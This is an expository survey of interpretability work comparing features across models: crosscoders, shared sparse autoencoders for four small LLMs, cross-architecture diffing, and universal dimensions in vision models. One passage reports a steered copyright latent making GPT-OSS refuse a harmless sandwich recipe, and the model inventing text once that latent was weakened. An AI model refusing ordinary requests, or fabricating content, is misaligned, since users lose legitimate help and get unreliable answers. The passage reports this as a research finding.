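When researchers train a separate dictionary for each model and match the latents afterward, every disagreement between the dictionaries lowers the measured overlap. They can instead train one set of latents to describe several models, then check which models use each latent. This requires no matching, because latent 500 is the same latent in every model. However, the training loss can make latents look more widely shared, or more exclusive, than they are.

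### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reads and reconstructs the activations of several layers or models at once. With two models, A and B, it works in three steps:

1. Both models process the same text, which gives two activation vectors, $a^A$ and $a^B$.
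2. Each model has its own encoder matrix. The crosscoder adds the two encoders' outputs and a bias, then sets negative values to zero, so each latent has a single activation $f_i$ for both models.
3. Each model has its own decoder matrix, which turns these common activations into a reconstruction of that model's vector.

In symbols, with $m$ standing for either model:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m W^m_{\text{enc}}\,a^m + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^m = W^m_{\text{dec}}\,f + b^m_{\text{dec}}.$$

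Every latent therefore has two decoder vectors, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$. They can have different numbers of coordinates, and nobody has to estimate a rotation between the models. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \lVert a^m - \hat a^m\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\big(\lVert d_i^A\rVert_2 + \lVert d_i^B\rVert_2\big).$$

If only model A represents a feature, a decoder vector for B would increase the penalty without improving any reconstruction, so training shrinks it toward zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

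$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A\rVert_2}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert_2 + \lVert d_i^B\rVert_2}.$$

A latent whose decoder vectors have length 2 in both models has a relative norm of 0.5 and counts as shared. If the length is 2 in model A and 0.05 in the other model, the relative norm is 0.98 and the latent counts as belonging to A.

The penalty has to add the two lengths for this to work. Suppose $d_i^A$ has length 1 and $d_i^B$ has length 0.1. The second vector adds 0.1 to the sum. If the penalty instead treated both as one long vector, with length $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 1.005$, the second would add only 0.005, and training would barely push it toward zero. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) reports that this alternative produces no exclusive latents.

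### Fine-tuned models and models of three sizes

Lindsey and colleagues first compared the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with that of the base model it was fine-tuned from. The relative norms of the 1 million latents formed three clear clusters, one for each model and one for shared latents. Each model had 4,000 to 5,000 latents of its own, so about 99% were shared. The two decoder vectors of almost every shared latent pointed in nearly the same direction, but a few thousand pairs had very low or negative similarity. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way.

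Like other comparisons of a fine-tuned model with its base model, this one provides little evidence about separately trained models. A second, more relevant experiment fitted one crosscoder to ten layers from each of three models of increasing size, then summarised the decoder lengths as four patterns. One pattern covered the early layers of all three models, and another covered their late layers. The other two covered the middle layers, one for the smallest model and one for the two larger models.

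This suggests that larger models develop new representations in their middle layers. Lan and colleagues found that the middle layers were the most similar across sizes, but they compared only latents they had already matched between models, so both results could be right. Lindsey and colleagues describe their analysis as very preliminary.

### Shared latents that look exclusive

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) show in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that a relative norm near 0 or 1 does not prove that a latent belongs to one model. They found two ways in which the L1 penalty can make a shared latent look specific to one model.

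The first is complete shrinkage. An L1 penalty reduces a latent's contribution by $\lambda/2$, as in the earlier example of a single autoencoder. Suppose a feature contributes 1.0 to the chat model's activations and 0.2 to the base model's, and $\lambda = 0.5$. After training, the contributions are 0.75 and 0, because 0.2 is less than the reduction of 0.25. The latent looks exclusive to the chat model, even though the base model represents the same feature at a fifth of the strength.

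The second is latent decoupling. A crosscoder can represent a common feature with one latent that has a decoder vector of length 1 in both models, or with two latents that are active on the same text, one for each model. Both solutions have a penalty of 2 per unit of activation, so the loss does not favour the shared latent.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues take a latent that appears exclusive to the chat model and find the multiple of its chat-model vector that best fits the base model's reconstruction error. They find a second multiple that best fits the base model's reconstruction, then compare both with the corresponding multiples for the chat model. If the latent is exclusive to the chat model, the vector should explain almost none of the base model's error and little of its reconstruction.

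They tested this on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. An L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 latents that looked exclusive to the chat model, but most failed the test. With BatchTopK, which does not penalise the length of decoder vectors, most of the apparently exclusive latents passed. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling because it limits how many latents can be active, and decoupling uses two latents where one would do. The Claude 3 Sonnet crosscoder had an L1 penalty, so some of its apparently exclusive latents may have been shared.

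Competition for space in the dictionary makes real differences between the models harder to find. Suppose a latent reduces one model's reconstruction error by 3 and adds a penalty of 1, for a net gain of 2. A latent that does this for both models has a net gain of 4. If the dictionary is too small for every feature, training favours the shared latent, and latents exclusive to one model have to cover more text to be worth including.

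Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents in small Claude models were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. The difference did not appear in artificial data with 450 known features and a dictionary of 4,096 latents, but it did with 700 features and 1,024 latents. They reduced the problem in the Claude models by designating about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents as always shared and giving them only 10–20% of the usual penalty. These latents captured much of what the models had in common, and most of the exclusive latents became interpretable.

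### SharedSAE and four model families

Fine-tuned pairs are a convenient test for these methods, but whether separately trained models can share a dictionary is a harder question. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a TopK autoencoder with 32,768 latents on the residual stream about 85% of the way through four base models from different developers: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B.

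The four models split text into tokens differently. One tokenizer may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". The alignment program reads all four token sequences in parallel and extends whichever piece is shortest until all four pieces match. It then keeps each model's activation at the last token of its piece. About 93% of the pieces were a single token in every model. The dataset contains 4 million aligned positions from English educational web pages.

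Each model has its own encoder and decoder. The latents to be used at a position come from a joint selection,

$$I = \mathrm{TopK}_{128}\Big(\sum_m \frac{z_m}{\lVert z_m\rVert}\Big),$$

where $z_m$ is the list of latent activations from model $m$'s encoder. The division prevents the model with the largest activations from deciding everything. For instance, suppose one model gives two latents activations of 300 and 400, and another gives them 4 and 1. The plain sums are 304 and 401, so the second latent wins. After division, the sums are 1.57 and 1.04, and the first one wins. In a trial without the division, Gemma accounted for 93% of the total.

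The loss has two main parts. One trains each decoder to reconstruct its own model's activations from that model's latent activations, and the other trains it to reconstruct them from every other model's latent activations, after a change of scale. On a random half of the training steps, one model selects the 128 latents alone, because someone who uses the dictionary later will usually run only one model. When Gemma selected alone, its reconstruction explained 73% of the variance with these solo steps in training, but only 16% in an early trial without them.

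Each of the four models has its own decoder vector for each latent. Latent 8319, for example, responds to the word "free" in all four models but has a separate decoder vector in each.

### How closely the four models agree

SharedSAE reconstructs the activations almost as well as separate autoencoders of the same size, trained on the same data. These are the shares of variance explained when each model selects its latents alone:

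| Model | Separate autoencoder | SharedSAE | SharedSAE as share of separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 83.8% | 80.4% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3.2 | 80.7% | 79.4% | 98.4% |
| OLMo 2 | 81.2% | 79.5% | 97.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 86.8% | 82.1% | 94.6% |
| Mean | 83.1% | 80.3% | 96.6% |

Ognev and colleagues then compared each latent's activations across the four models. The shared dictionary's median correlation was 0.785 with solo selection. For separate dictionaries, they paired every latent with its best match in another model and got a median of 0.43. Two separate dictionaries trained on the same model, Qwen3, with different seeds reached 0.77.

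The 1.8 partly reflects how weakly the separate dictionaries matched. Wang and colleagues found an average best correlation of 0.64 between Pythia and Mamba with TopK autoencoders, although they searched all layers and both models had the same training text. The separate dictionaries here were also trained on only 3.9 million distinct positions, repeated many times. Ghosh and colleagues found that latents are still far from their final directions after 5 million tokens, so more data might narrow the gap.

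To measure how many models use a latent, Ognev and colleagues count the positions $n_m$ at which each model selects it alone, and compute

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_m n_m\big)^2}{\sum_m n_m^2}.$$

The score is 4 if all four models use a latent equally often and 1 if only one uses it. SharedSAE scored 3.88. However, randomly exchanging latents of similar frequency still gave 3.65, because the measure depends only on how often each model uses a latent, not on whether the models use it on the same text.

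Agreement at individual positions is better evidence. When each model selected its own 128 latents, all four shared an average of 59, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Reconstructing the activations from only the shared latents explained 72.5% of the variance.

A simpler count asks which models select a latent on at least 0.1% of tokens:

| Models that use the latent | Latents | Share of latents above the threshold |
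|---|---|---|
| All four | 10,776 | 79% |
| Two or three | 1,650 | 12% |
| One | 1,144 | 8% |
| None | 19,190 | – |

More than half of the dictionary's latents activate too rarely to be classified this way. The single-model group also depends on sample size, since only 305 of the 1,397 latents that seemed to belong to one model in a sample of 20,000 tokens still did in a sample of 100,000. Ognev and colleagues examined the encoders' outputs, before any selection, for the 66 single-model latents whose activations had little or no measurable correlation with those in other models. Only 24 of them, 0.07% of the dictionary, responded in just one model, and 21 of those belonged to Gemma.

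The models may have less than 99.93% of their features in common, because training discourages latents that work for only one model. Such latents do badly on the part of the loss that reconstructs one model from another. Features exclusive to one model may therefore be missing from the dictionary and account for some of the variance it leaves unexplained.

### Agreement that comes from the training

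Joint selection can make latents look shared across models when they are not. If all four models must use the same 128 latents, those latents are active at the same positions by construction. Ognev and colleagues trained SPARC, an earlier method with joint selection, on their data. The median correlation between models was 0.94 with joint selection and 0.00 with solo selection.

The zero exaggerates the disagreement, because SPARC's models agree on about 7,600 common latents. Outside that group, Gemma hardly uses the dictionary and the other three models use it inconsistently. The same change lowers SharedSAE's correlation from 0.90 to 0.785, so most of its agreement remains. All the agreement figures in the previous section therefore come from solo selection.

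Even with solo selection, training had already pushed the encoders to agree. In a smaller run, removing the loss for reconstructing one model's activations from another's lowered the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70 and halved the overlap between the 50 positions that most strongly activate a latent in each model, from 20 to 10. That loss therefore creates some of the agreement, but much remains when it is removed. The run still used joint selection, so it does not show how much agreement would remain if nothing in training encouraged it.

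Adding a model after the dictionary is finished is a stronger test, because the new model cannot influence which features the dictionary contains. Ognev and colleagues left out each of the four models in turn, trained the dictionary on the other three, and then trained only a new encoder and decoder for the missing one. With solo selection, these explained on average 97.9% as much variance as the missing model's own autoencoder.

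They also added two models from outside the original group. Qwen3.5-2B, which uses a different kind of attention in three-quarters of its blocks, reached 97.2%, and Hunyuan-1.8B, from another developer, reached 101%. This suggests that the latents are not only compromises between the original models. If they were, new models should fit much worse. But the new encoder learns from the latents that the original models select, so the results are better evidence about reconstruction than about agreement.

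The text could also explain some of the agreement. All the models process the same words, and a latent for the word "free" would help to reconstruct almost any network that processes it. The median correlation was still 0.72 on Wikipedia text, which the dictionary had not seen. This rules out a peculiarity of the training pages, but the models were still given the same text as each other, which could explain some of the agreement. Attaching a network with random weights to the dictionary, like those Heap and colleagues used, would show how much of the fit requires learned features.

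Two other measurements compare the latents' decoder vectors instead of which latents the models select, and both show weaker agreement. The arrangement of the decoder vectors is more similar across models than in shuffled pairs, with SVCCA scores of 0.34 and 0.17. The other test added each latent's decoder vector to the model's activations and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with 0.00 for mismatched latents. Different tokenizers and languages lower this overlap. For example, one latent for rock layers promoted English words in Gemma and Chinese words in Qwen. As with the dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues matched, the models agree more on when a latent is active than on what it does.

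### Other designs, and the cost of sharing

The idea of training one dictionary for several separately trained models came partly from research on vision models. In Universal Sparse Autoencoders (Harrish Thasarathan and others, 2025), the encoder of one randomly chosen model produces a code for each batch of inputs, and every model's decoder reconstructs that model's activations from the code. This favors latents that carry information about all the models and trains each encoder to work without the others.

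Ognev and colleagues wrote their own version for the four language models. It explained 76.0% of the variance, less than SharedSAE's 80.3%. Frequent latents were consistent across the models but rare ones were not, and the median correlation over all latents was zero. An ordinary crosscoder explained even less of the variance, 57.4% on average and only 23.3% for Gemma.

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, align models and find features in separate steps. They first train an encoder and decoder for each model that map to and from a shared space of 3,072 dimensions, with no sparsity. One part of the loss pulls together the vectors that different models produce for the same text and pushes apart those for different texts. They then fit a single TopK autoencoder to this space, with 32,768 latents and 32 active at a time.

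On the same text, any two models' sets of active latents overlapped by 0.59 to 0.61 on average, measured as the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either. An overlap of 0.6 means that the two models share about 24 of their 32 active latents. Random sets would overlap by about 0.001. OLMo, which Kim and colleagues attached after training the autoencoder, overlapped with the others just as much.

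This is weak evidence of common features, because the autoencoder receives vectors that earlier training has already made similar. Kim and colleagues had also screened the models for compatibility. They fitted a linear map between each of nine candidates and a Llama model, and checked how often it identified the matching activation among 4,096. Four candidates scored at least 98.6%. They excluded the other five, which all scored below 5% and included Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-4B. The overlap of 0.6 therefore applies only to models that a linear map could already align.

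Two models may share features even when a linear map between their activations fails. SharedSAE worked reasonably well for a smaller Gemma 3 model, though at a later layer. In a test with an earlier version of its dictionary, reconstructing one model's activations from another's through the shared latents explained 72.6% of the variance on average, while the best linear map between the raw activations explained 61.0%.

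Sharing a dictionary worsens reconstruction more than the headline percentages suggest. SharedSAE keeps 96.6% of the explained variance, but the unexplained part grows by about a sixth, from 16.9% to 19.7%. Kim and colleagues also put the reconstructions back into each model and measured its next-token loss. The shared autoencoder raised the loss by 0.19 to 0.40, compared with 0.06 to 0.13 for separate ones. They describe this as retaining 94–99% of the separate autoencoders' usefulness, but the baseline for that figure sets the activation to zero, which raises the loss by 4.5 to 8.7.

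### Searching for features that only one model has

Researchers can also use joint training to look directly for differences between models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, using 100 million aligned pairs of middle-layer activations. In an ordinary crosscoder with BatchTopK, the 500 latents that leaned most toward Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, and the 500 that leaned most toward Qwen averaged 0.17. The limits are 1 for latents exclusive to Llama and 0 for those exclusive to Qwen. Neither average is close to its limit, so this crosscoder gave no clean set of exclusive latents.

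Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some latents for each model. Of 131,072 latents, 5% can reconstruct only Llama's activations, another 5% only Qwen's, and the remaining 90% both. In artificial data with 2,048 known features, this design found more of the features exclusive to one model than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it also more often marked features as exclusive when they were not. They chose the 5% before training, so it is not an estimate of how much the two models differ.

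Qwen's reserved latents included one for alignment with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party and narrower ones for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Llama had one for American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek version of Qwen3-8B, the DeepSeek model also had a latent for Communist Party alignment. This is not an independent replication, because the two models with that latent both come from Qwen3-8B. GPT-OSS had a latent for calling itself ChatGPT and another, which the researchers had not expected, for refusing requests on copyright grounds.

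They checked these latents by steering, which means adding a multiple of a latent's decoder vector to the model's activations as it generates text. Strengthening the copyright latent made GPT-OSS refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it removed the refusals, although the model then usually invented the requested text instead of reproducing it. Across 30 prompts, steering the Communist Party latent changed Qwen's answers but had almost no effect on Llama's, and the reverse was true for the American exceptionalism latent.

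Jiralerspong and Bricken also ran a check that does not depend on how the crosscoder divides latents into shared and exclusive. They trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate each latent's vector. They then steered both models and had Claude rate how similar the effects were, from 1 to 5. Claude rated the effects as completely different for all the political latents and the three from the second comparison. This is evidence against the reserved places being the only reason the latents looked exclusive. But a poor linear map could also produce that rating, and they call the measure a proxy.

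Most of the reserved latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The broad Communist Party latent appeared in all three training runs with different seeds, but the American exceptionalism latent appeared in only two, and the latents for narrower Chinese topics were similarly inconsistent.

When a latent is exclusive to one model, the other model may still represent the same concept. For example, Llama may spread information about the Communist Party's positions over several latents, with no single direction that corresponds to Qwen's.

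## Recurring dimensions in 162 vision models

Studies of language models usually compare only a few separately trained networks at a time. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares 162 image networks that differ in architecture, training task and training data. It compares how similarly each model represents pairs of images from the same set, instead of training one dictionary on all the models, as Universal Sparse Autoencoders would have required.

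### Earlier searches for common units

*Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman et al., 2023) reports a search for single units that recur across eight vision models, three of which generate images. A unit's activation map gives its activation at every position in an image. The researchers produced 1,600 images with a generator, passed them to a recognition model, scaled both models' maps to a common size and correlated every unit of one model with every unit of the other. They kept a pair only if each unit was among the five in its model that correlated most strongly with the other. When they compared a generator with several recognition models, they kept a generator unit only if it had such a partner in every one. After they grouped similar units, about 50 concepts usually remained, such as contours, the colour red and hands.

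Fifty is the number of concepts, so it gives little indication of what share of the models' units have counterparts. Some matches may also depend on things that merely occur together. In one image of a dog whose tongue was not visible, units for tongues in two models were active where the tongue would normally be.

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) counted these neurons in larger models, treating two neurons as matched only if each was the other's nearest neighbour. In vision models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters, the number of matched neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has only about four times as many matched ones, so their share falls by about 60%. Language models with up to 30 billion parameters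 showed the same pattern, which supports Gurnee and colleagues' suggestion that universal neurons become rarer as models grow. These counts are not comparable with the 1–5% in GPT-2, because two neurons can be each other's nearest neighbours without being highly correlated.

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, compared the principal components of each layer instead of its neurons. These components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Chen and Bonner tested how well a weighted combination of another network's activations could predict each component's values on 872 photographs. A component's universality score is the median correlation between its values and these predictions.

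They did this for more than 200,000 components in three groups of trained networks. Networks in one group differed only in seed, those in another in architecture, and those in the third in training task. In all three groups, most components scored near 0 and a small minority scored near 1. So even networks that differ only in seed have many directions that the others cannot predict.

### From photographs to 50 dimensions

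Mahner and colleagues used 22,248 photographs from THINGS, an image database, with 12 photographs of each of 1,854 kinds of object. They ran every model on all the photographs and recorded the activations in the penultimate layer, the last one before the output. They then computed the similarity of every two photographs within each model:

$$S_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

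Here $z_i$ is the model's activation vector for photograph $i$, and $\sigma$ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. The best $\sigma$ was usually 0.4 to 0.5 times the median distance between photographs. At 0.5 times, two photographs have a similarity of 0.61 at half the median distance, 0.14 at the median distance, and 0.0003 at twice the median distance. The matrix therefore mainly records which photographs are close together.

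Models of different widths are easy to compare because every matrix has one row and one column per photograph. Rotating or reordering a model's activations also leaves its matrix unchanged, so nobody has to align the models first.

The next step approximates each matrix with 50 dimensions:

$$\min_{W \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert S - WW^{\top}\rVert_F^2.$$

Each column of $W$ is a dimension, and its entries, called loadings, give the strength of that dimension in each photograph. Suppose a model has one dimension for animals and one for brown things. A dog has loadings of 0.8 and 0.3, a cat 0.7 and 0, and a wooden chair 0 and 0.6. The approximate similarity of two photographs is the product of their loadings on each dimension, summed over all dimensions. This gives 0.56 for the dog and the cat, 0.18 for the dog and the chair, and 0 for the cat and the chair.

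No loading may be negative. Without this rule, any rotation of $W$ would give the same $WW^{\top}$, so the individual columns would be arbitrary. Most rotations make some loadings negative, so the rule excludes them.

### Matching and correcting for chance

To compare two models, Mahner and colleagues used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the models' dimensions one to one. The similarity of a pair is the squared cosine of the two lists of loadings, so a cosine of 0.7 gives a similarity of 0.49.

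Two lists without negative numbers almost always have a positive cosine, even if they are unrelated. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the photographs in one model's $W$, repeated the matching and recorded the new similarity. They did this 1,000 times and took the 95th percentile, $a$, as the chance level. The corrected similarity is

$$s_{\text{adj}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s-a}{1-a}\right).$$

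For example, a raw similarity of 0.55 and a chance level of 0.10 give a corrected similarity of 0.50. A dimension's universality is the average corrected similarity with its partners in the other 161 models.

The 8,100 dimensions scored between 0.0003 and 0.54, with an average of 0.196. Even a perfectly universal dimension would score below 1, because the factorisation varies with its random starting point. When the researchers factorised one model's matrix several times, the median agreement between matching dimensions was 0.84. The top score of 0.54 is 64% of this ceiling, and the average is 23%.

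This ceiling does not account for differences between training runs, and Mahner and colleagues point out that it would probably be lower if they also retrained each model from a new seed. Some of the gap between 0.54 and 0.84 may therefore come from the seed rather than from differences in design, as in Wang and colleagues' comparison of Pythia and Mamba.

One-to-one matching also gives a dimension a low score when another model splits it into several, as in the earlier example of general and specific car neurons. So a "model-specific" dimension may carry information that other models also contain but divide differently among their dimensions.

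### What the common dimensions represent

The researchers grouped similar dimensions and chose 1,059 representatives for raters to label. For each one, raters saw the 64 photographs with the highest loadings, limited to one photograph per kind of object. They judged whether the photographs shared a concept, a visual appearance, both or neither.

For the least universal dimensions, most raters chose "neither" 78% of the time. For the most universal, this fell to 4%, and 80% had a common concept, with or without a common appearance. These are some of the dimensions:

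| Photographs with the highest loadings | Raters' label | Universality |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared food | Concept | 0.30 |
| Plants, mostly green | Both | 0.29 |
| Round objects such as dials and wheels | Appearance | 0.15 |
| No visible theme | Neither | 0.01 |

The labels are somewhat noisy. Two random halves of a dimension's raters agreed on the most common label only 57% of the time. But a test without raters gave a similar result. More universal dimensions were usually easier to predict from the meanings of the objects' names (a correlation of 0.62), but not from simple image statistics such as brightness and colour (0.00).

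The choice of layer affects what the models have in common. A tenth of the way through the networks, average universality was 0.377, almost twice that of the penultimate layer, but raters labelled only 3% of these early dimensions as "concept". This fits the examples in "Zoom In", where the recurring features were simple, such as curves. The photographs may also favour concepts, since the researchers chose them to cover many kinds of object.

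### Universal dimensions are not more important

How widely a dimension recurs across models is barely correlated with its importance within its own model. Mahner and colleagues measured importance by removing one dimension at a time and calculating how much less of the model's similarity matrix the other 49 could explain. Across all 8,100 dimensions, the correlation between universality and importance was 0.01. Within individual models, the median correlation was 0.08.

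Model-specific dimensions therefore matter about as much to a model's geometry as common ones do. A description of only a vision model's common dimensions would be easy to read but would omit much of what determines which images the model represents as similar. In sparse autoencoders for GPT-2, by contrast, removing unstable latents barely changed the reconstruction.

It also seems to conflict with Chen and Bonner's finding that universal components tend to have high variance. The results probably differ because Chen and Bonner included every component of each layer, even those with almost no variance, which other networks can hardly predict. Mahner and colleagues fitted only 50 dimensions to each model, so few of them are likely to be negligible. High variance also does not guarantee universality, since Chen and Bonner found large differences in universality among the ten components with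 the most variance.

A dimension can be important for the similarity matrix without affecting the model's output. The matrix reflects all differences between activation vectors, but the output depends only on what the last layer uses from them. Suppose the last layer uses only the first of two coordinates. Images at (3, 0) and (3, 5) then produce the same output, although the second coordinate places them far apart. A dimension that contributes little to the matrix can also have a large effect on the output, because the last layer may multiply a small difference by a large weight.

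Testing whether a network uses a dimension requires changing the network's activations and measuring the effect on its output. Mahner and colleagues removed dimensions only from the factorisation. Intervening on the network would be harder, because each dimension is a list of loadings on photographs and does not necessarily correspond to a single direction in activation space. Neurons are easier to remove, and Dravid and colleagues report that their models performed much worse without the matched neurons. This is evidence that networks use the matched neurons, but it does not show that the other neurons are unused.

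### Architecture, training and size

To look for causes of universality, Mahner and colleagues averaged the scores of each model's 50 dimensions and compared groups of models that differed mainly in the factor being tested. They adjusted the p-values for the number of tests.

| What differs | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 | No significant difference (p = 0.33) |
| Visual task | 23 | Clear difference (p < 0.001) |
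| Type of self-supervised training | 10 | No significant difference (p = 0.065) |
| Training with or without captions | 9 | No significant difference (p = 0.43) |
| ImageNet with 1,000 or 21,000 categories | 12 | No significant difference (p > 0.99) |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 101 | Correlation of −0.04 |
| Number of parameters | 162 | Correlation of 0.08 |

They conclude that no single factor accounts for universality. The evidence is strongest for size and accuracy, which they could test on many models. A test on only nine or ten models can easily miss a real effect. In one group of ten, for example, models trained by contrastive methods, which mostly train a model to tell different images apart, scored higher than other self-supervised models by a large margin, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

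The training task had a clear effect in one comparison of networks with the same design and training images. These networks learned different tasks, such as classifying objects, estimating depth or removing noise. Object classification led to the highest universality and noise removal to the lowest. The difference was 0.125, which is large compared with the overall average of 0.196.

Very narrow training data may also lower scores. Among four networks with the same design, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056 and the one trained on scenes 0.086, while the two trained on more varied images scored 0.102 and 0.106. The datasets also differed in size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety. By contrast, seven models trained on different large collections of captioned web images scored more alike than seven randomly chosen models would.

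These scores depend on which models are in the collection. Of the 162 models, 64 learned to classify the same ImageNet categories, so a network trained to estimate depth has fewer similarly trained models to match. When the researchers scored each model only against other architecture families, the ranking stayed similar (correlation 0.83). This comparison still favors models that share a common training task, because the other families also contain many ImageNet classifiers.

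### Brain responses and human judgments

If common dimensions reflect the visual world and not just the habits of model developers, they should also resemble representations in animals. Mahner and colleagues used electrode recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, in two macaques that had seen the same photographs. Models with higher average universality predicted this activity more accurately (a correlation of 0.74), and the more universal half of each model's dimensions predicted it better than the other half.

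The comparison with people used about 4.6 million judgments. In each, a person saw three objects and chose the one least like the other two. More universal dimensions again predicted these choices better (a correlation of 0.76). The more universal half of a model's dimensions predicted 42% of the choices, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing.

These are correlations across models, so another property of the models could explain them. A more direct test used nine models that other researchers had trained further to match human similarity judgments. Universality rose in eight of the nine, and the average across all nine rose from 0.203 to 0.258. Their predictions of macaque activity and human choices also improved.

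Chen and Bonner found a similar link in brain scans of eight people. In their three groups of trained networks, a component's universality correlated at 0.61 to 0.68 with how well the scans predicted it. Much of this came from high-variance components, but correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 remained after they controlled for each component's rank by variance. When they reduced each network to its 10 or 5 most universal components, its representational similarity to the brain, measured by comparing distances between images, stayed about the same or rose slightly.

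Human vision may use more than ten dimensions. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner, 2024) reports that different people share dimensions across nearly four orders of magnitude. Comparisons of distances mostly reflect the few dimensions with the most variance, so they can miss agreement in the rest.

### What untrained networks have in common

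These networks all process photographs of the same world, so they might agree even if they had learned nothing. To test this, Mahner and colleagues computed dimensions for untrained versions of 79 architectures, for the raw pixels of the photographs and for random noise.

| Dimensions from | Compared with | Average universality |
|---|---|---|
| Trained networks | Trained networks | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks | Trained networks | 0.047 |
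| Pixels | Trained networks | 0.031 |
| Random noise | Trained networks | 0.030 |
| Untrained networks | Untrained networks | 0.223 |

The score for noise is slightly above zero because about 5% of chance matches exceed the 95th percentile. Pixels score no higher than noise, and untrained networks score only slightly higher. The dimensions that trained networks share are therefore not just the main patterns of light and colour in the photographs, and they are mostly absent before training.

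But untrained networks agree with one another about as much as trained ones do. This agreement can only come from the images and what the architectures have in common. Plausibly, layers with random weights tend to keep similar inputs close together and dissimilar inputs far apart, so different untrained networks produce similar matrices. Their individual neurons would still differ, which would explain why Dravid and colleagues found few matching neurons in untrained networks. Scoring the pixel dimensions against the untrained networks would help show how much of the agreement comes from the images alone.

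On these figures, training changes what the networks have in common more than how much they have in common, and Chen and Bonner's results fit this. In the penultimate layer of their untrained networks, the most universal components represented simple properties such as broad changes in brightness. Distances between images along these components were almost uncorrelated with differences in the meaning of the images' captions (0.05). For the most universal components of networks trained on different tasks, the correlation was 0.37.

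The link to brains also changes with training. Among Mahner and colleagues' untrained networks, universality had almost no correlation with how well a model predicted macaque activity (0.06). It did correlate with how accurately a model predicted human choices (0.67), but these networks were right only 35% of the time, barely better than guessing. The evidence that trained networks' common dimensions come from learning is therefore stronger in the macaque recordings than in the human choices.

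## Whether whole representations converge as models grow

Comparisons of neurons, latents or dimensions depend on how researchers divide a representation into parts. Another line of research compares whole representations by checking whether two models treat the same items as similar. Its best-known claim comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which argues that neural networks with different training data, tasks and even modalities (kinds of data, such as images and text) are converging on one statistical model of reality. In its strongest form, this means that a good enough language model trained only on text would treat the same things as similar as a good enough vision model trained only on images.

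The name "Platonic representation hypothesis" refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and text are like those shadows, and a model that predicts either of them well has to represent the reality that produces them. Huh and colleagues expect representations to become more similar as models grow because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models can get closer to the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

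They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world. The proof concerns models that learn to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. With enough data, the dot product of two representations in such a model becomes

$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c,$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur together and $c$ is a constant. Suppose that beaches and gulls each occur in 10% of scenes, and both occur in 4%. The logarithm is then $\log(0.04/0.01) = 1.39$, whether the model learns from photographs or from captions. This requires every event to have exactly one photograph and one caption. Real data is not like that, and Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write but hard to photograph. They therefore expect two modalities to agree only as far as they contain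 the same information.

### Counting common neighbours

To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues used the mutual nearest-neighbour measure. It takes $n$ items, such as photographs with captions, and finds each item's $k$ nearest neighbours in both models. The score is the average share of neighbours that the models have in common:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N^A_k(i)\cap N^B_k(i)|}{k}.$$

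Here $N^A_k(i)$ is the set of item $i$'s neighbours in model A. In this invented example with five items and $k=2$, the vision model groups items mostly by appearance and the language model groups them by kind:

| Item | Neighbours in the vision model | Neighbours in the language model | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | lemon, tennis ball | lemon, orange | 0.5 |
| Lemon | tennis ball, banana | banana, orange | 0.5 |
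| Orange | basketball, tennis ball | lemon, banana | 0 |
| Tennis ball | lemon, orange | basketball, orange | 0.5 |
| Basketball | orange, tennis ball | tennis ball, orange | 1 |

The score is 0.5, which is no better than chance. Each item has only four possible neighbours, so two randomly chosen pairs of neighbours will share one on average. In general, the chance level is $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours and $n$ items. The measure also ignores distances. The basketball scores 1 even if the orange is very close to it in one model and far away in the other.

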